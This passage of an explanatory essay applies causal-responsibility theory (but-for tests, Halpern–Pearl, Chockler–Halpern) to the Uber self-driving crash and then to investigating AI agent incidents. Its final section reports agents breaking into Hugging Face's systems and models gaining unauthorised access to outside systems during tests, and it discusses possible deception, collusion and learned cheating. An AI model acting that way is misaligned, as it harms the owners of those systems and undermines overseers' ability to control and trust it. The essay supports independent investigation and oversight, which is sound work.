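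The investigators tested Uber's design in a similar way. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with this braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a moving dummy and found that a standard Volvo either missed it or slowed a great deal.

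Uber ran a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things since the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulation suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary. Someone could find out by rerunning the old software with one change at a time.

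Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Nobody can rerun those months with stricter supervision, so the NTSB relied on research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. The claim that better supervision would have kept the operator attentive is a well-supported causal hypothesis, but the investigators couldn't verify it as directly as the claims about braking.

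The NTSB ruled out several other explanations. Inspectors found no mechanical defect, the log recorded no sensor failure, and nothing blocked the operator's view. She had a valid licence, had completed Uber's training and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Fatigue was unlikely given her work and phone records. The NTSB also excluded drugs and alcohol, but on weaker evidence. Nobody gave her the drug test that Uber's policy required after a crash, so the NTSB relied on a police expert who examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for testing.

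### When changing one factor is not enough

Under the usual legal test, called the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. On the NTSB's evidence, several factors probably pass this test, because there would have been no crash if the operator had watched the road, if Volvo's braking had been on, if the software had predicted Herzberg's path, or if she had waited to cross.

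The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. In the COMPAS discussion, the defendant's arrest and unemployment were each enough for a high-risk rating. Removing either one alone would not have changed the rating, so neither passes the test, and the rating seems to have no cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a solution in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). In their approach, one may imagine that some other factors were different before removing the suspected cause. If the defendant had a job, removing the arrest would change his rating, so the arrest counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to his unemployment. Halpern and Pearl restrict which changes are allowed, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. The most important restriction is that the result must still occur if the other factors change but the suspected cause remains. Giving the defendant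 a job meets this condition, since he would still be rated high risk because of the arrest.

Halpern revised the definition in 2015 to allow holding other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the arrest and the unemployment together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern used the earlier definition to measure how close a factor came to being decisive, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The degree of responsibility is

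1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on this factor. In an election won 6–5, each voter on the winning side is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch to make the vote 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The defendant's arrest has a degree of 1/2.

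### Applying the measure to the crash

The crash resembles the 6–5 election because any one of several safeguards would probably have prevented it. The operator's distraction, the disabled Volvo braking, Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's failure to predict her path each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the measure can't rank them. It also doesn't divide responsibility into shares, since the four degrees add up to 4.

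It does distinguish them from the one-second delay, which fails the but-for test. If only the delay had been removed, the system would still have calculated at 1.2 seconds that it couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, so it wouldn't have braked hard.

Suppose the system had predicted Herzberg's path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact. At the logged speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and required it to build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so stopping would have taken about 42 metres. The car would have stopped in time without the delay, but the delay would have left it 28 metres away when it could start braking, and it would have needed about 40 metres to stop. Correcting the prediction is the one other change needed to make the crash depend on the delay, so the delay's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

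Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, so this doesn't mean that the delay was half as blameworthy as anything else. Someone's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. For example, suppose ten people in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which gun holds the only live bullet. The person with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

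Judging blame for the crash therefore requires knowing what each party could have foreseen. The operator knew that Uber banned phones. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for them. It also knew that some operators used their phones. But even this definition doesn't determine how much care Uber owed the public, or whether it was fair to expect one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

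Prosecutors and the courts dealt with criminal liability separately from the crash investigation. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Who chooses the causal model

Halpern and Pearl's definition works on a structural model, which lists the relevant factors and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. A simple model of the crash might say

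crash = Herzberg crosses **and** the operator looks away **and** Volvo's braking is off **and** the software mispredicts

One objection is that choosing the factors already involves social judgments. A model containing only the operator and Herzberg would make the crash look like an ordinary case of careless driving. Another model might include the brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway leading to the spot where Herzberg crossed. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

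One reply is that a written model at least lets others challenge these choices. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock accept that choosing factors is partly subjective but argue that some models are better than others. If adding the Volvo's disabled braking to a model reveals another cause, for example, a critic can point out what the smaller model left out. In *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner similarly use structural models, expressing different definitions of accountability as causal diagrams so that designers can compare the definitions and check a planned system against them. A diagram of Uber's arrangements could have shown that the operator's supervisors could learn of her conduct only through videos they seldom watched.

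The reply works well against a model that omits something important, but it doesn't settle which of the included factors should count as the probable cause. The NTSB's evidence suggests that several factors were necessary, yet the agency put the operator's distraction first and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. This may be because the NTSB regarded software errors as normal in an experimental system, where the operator's job was to catch them. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people tend to pick out abnormal factors as causes. But "normal" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. Watching a show at the wheel breaks the rules, but an employer who knew the research would expect operators to lose attention after many uneventful trips.

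The list of causes matters more than their ranking for preventing another crash. The NTSB made recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities.

### Investigating AI agents

Engineers at Uber wrote the rules about the one-second delay and could explain why they did. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out long tasks by using other software. Its behaviour comes largely from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents.

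The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes two sets of questions. The first concerns what happened:

- which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards;
- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident;
- whether it tried to deceive people or worked with other agents;
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

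The last question is a counterfactual, so researchers can't answer it from a record of the incident. They have to put the same model in similar situations and see what it does.

The second set concerns root causes. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data automatically for similar behaviour. They could gather further evidence by changing a model's internal states, as the hiring researchers did.

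METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the agent's behaviour changes. This is a but-for test applied to training, and it can fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent learned to cheat from two sets of exercises, either of which would have been enough. If researchers remove one set at a time and retrain, the agent still cheats, and they may wrongly conclude that neither set caused the cheating. They would have to remove both sets together to find the cause. Each test may also require expensive retraining, whereas Uber could simulate the crash with software it already had.

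A few test runs without misbehaviour are not enough to show that a remedy works. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs and the remedy does nothing, there is still a 13% chance that 100 test runs will show no misbehaviour. Investigators also need to vary the situation, since the remedy might suppress the behaviour only in the scenario that developers used to train it away.

Anthropic has described how it looked for the causes of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It first reported that the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. It later withdrew this explanation as too strong, after its researchers reran models from points in the records with altered evidence and found that one model usually continued even when the evidence made a simulation less likely.

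The researchers then looked in training for the origin of this biased reasoning. They found examples of it, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and they couldn't identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced the bias in a separate test. This is evidence for a remedy, but it doesn't show what caused the bias.

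Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its researchers. OpenAI allowed much less after the Hugging Face incident. METR wrote in its August report that two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set these terms. Within these limits, the researchers could hardly establish whether training had produced the behaviour.

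In November OpenAI announced further assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside experts should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

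Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an agency modelled on the NTSB, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The agency could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, so investigators would no longer depend on a company's consent. It would also need the power to run the models and test changes to their training, because an AI agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its actions. In the Uber case, the car's log recorded the rule that kept it from braking.
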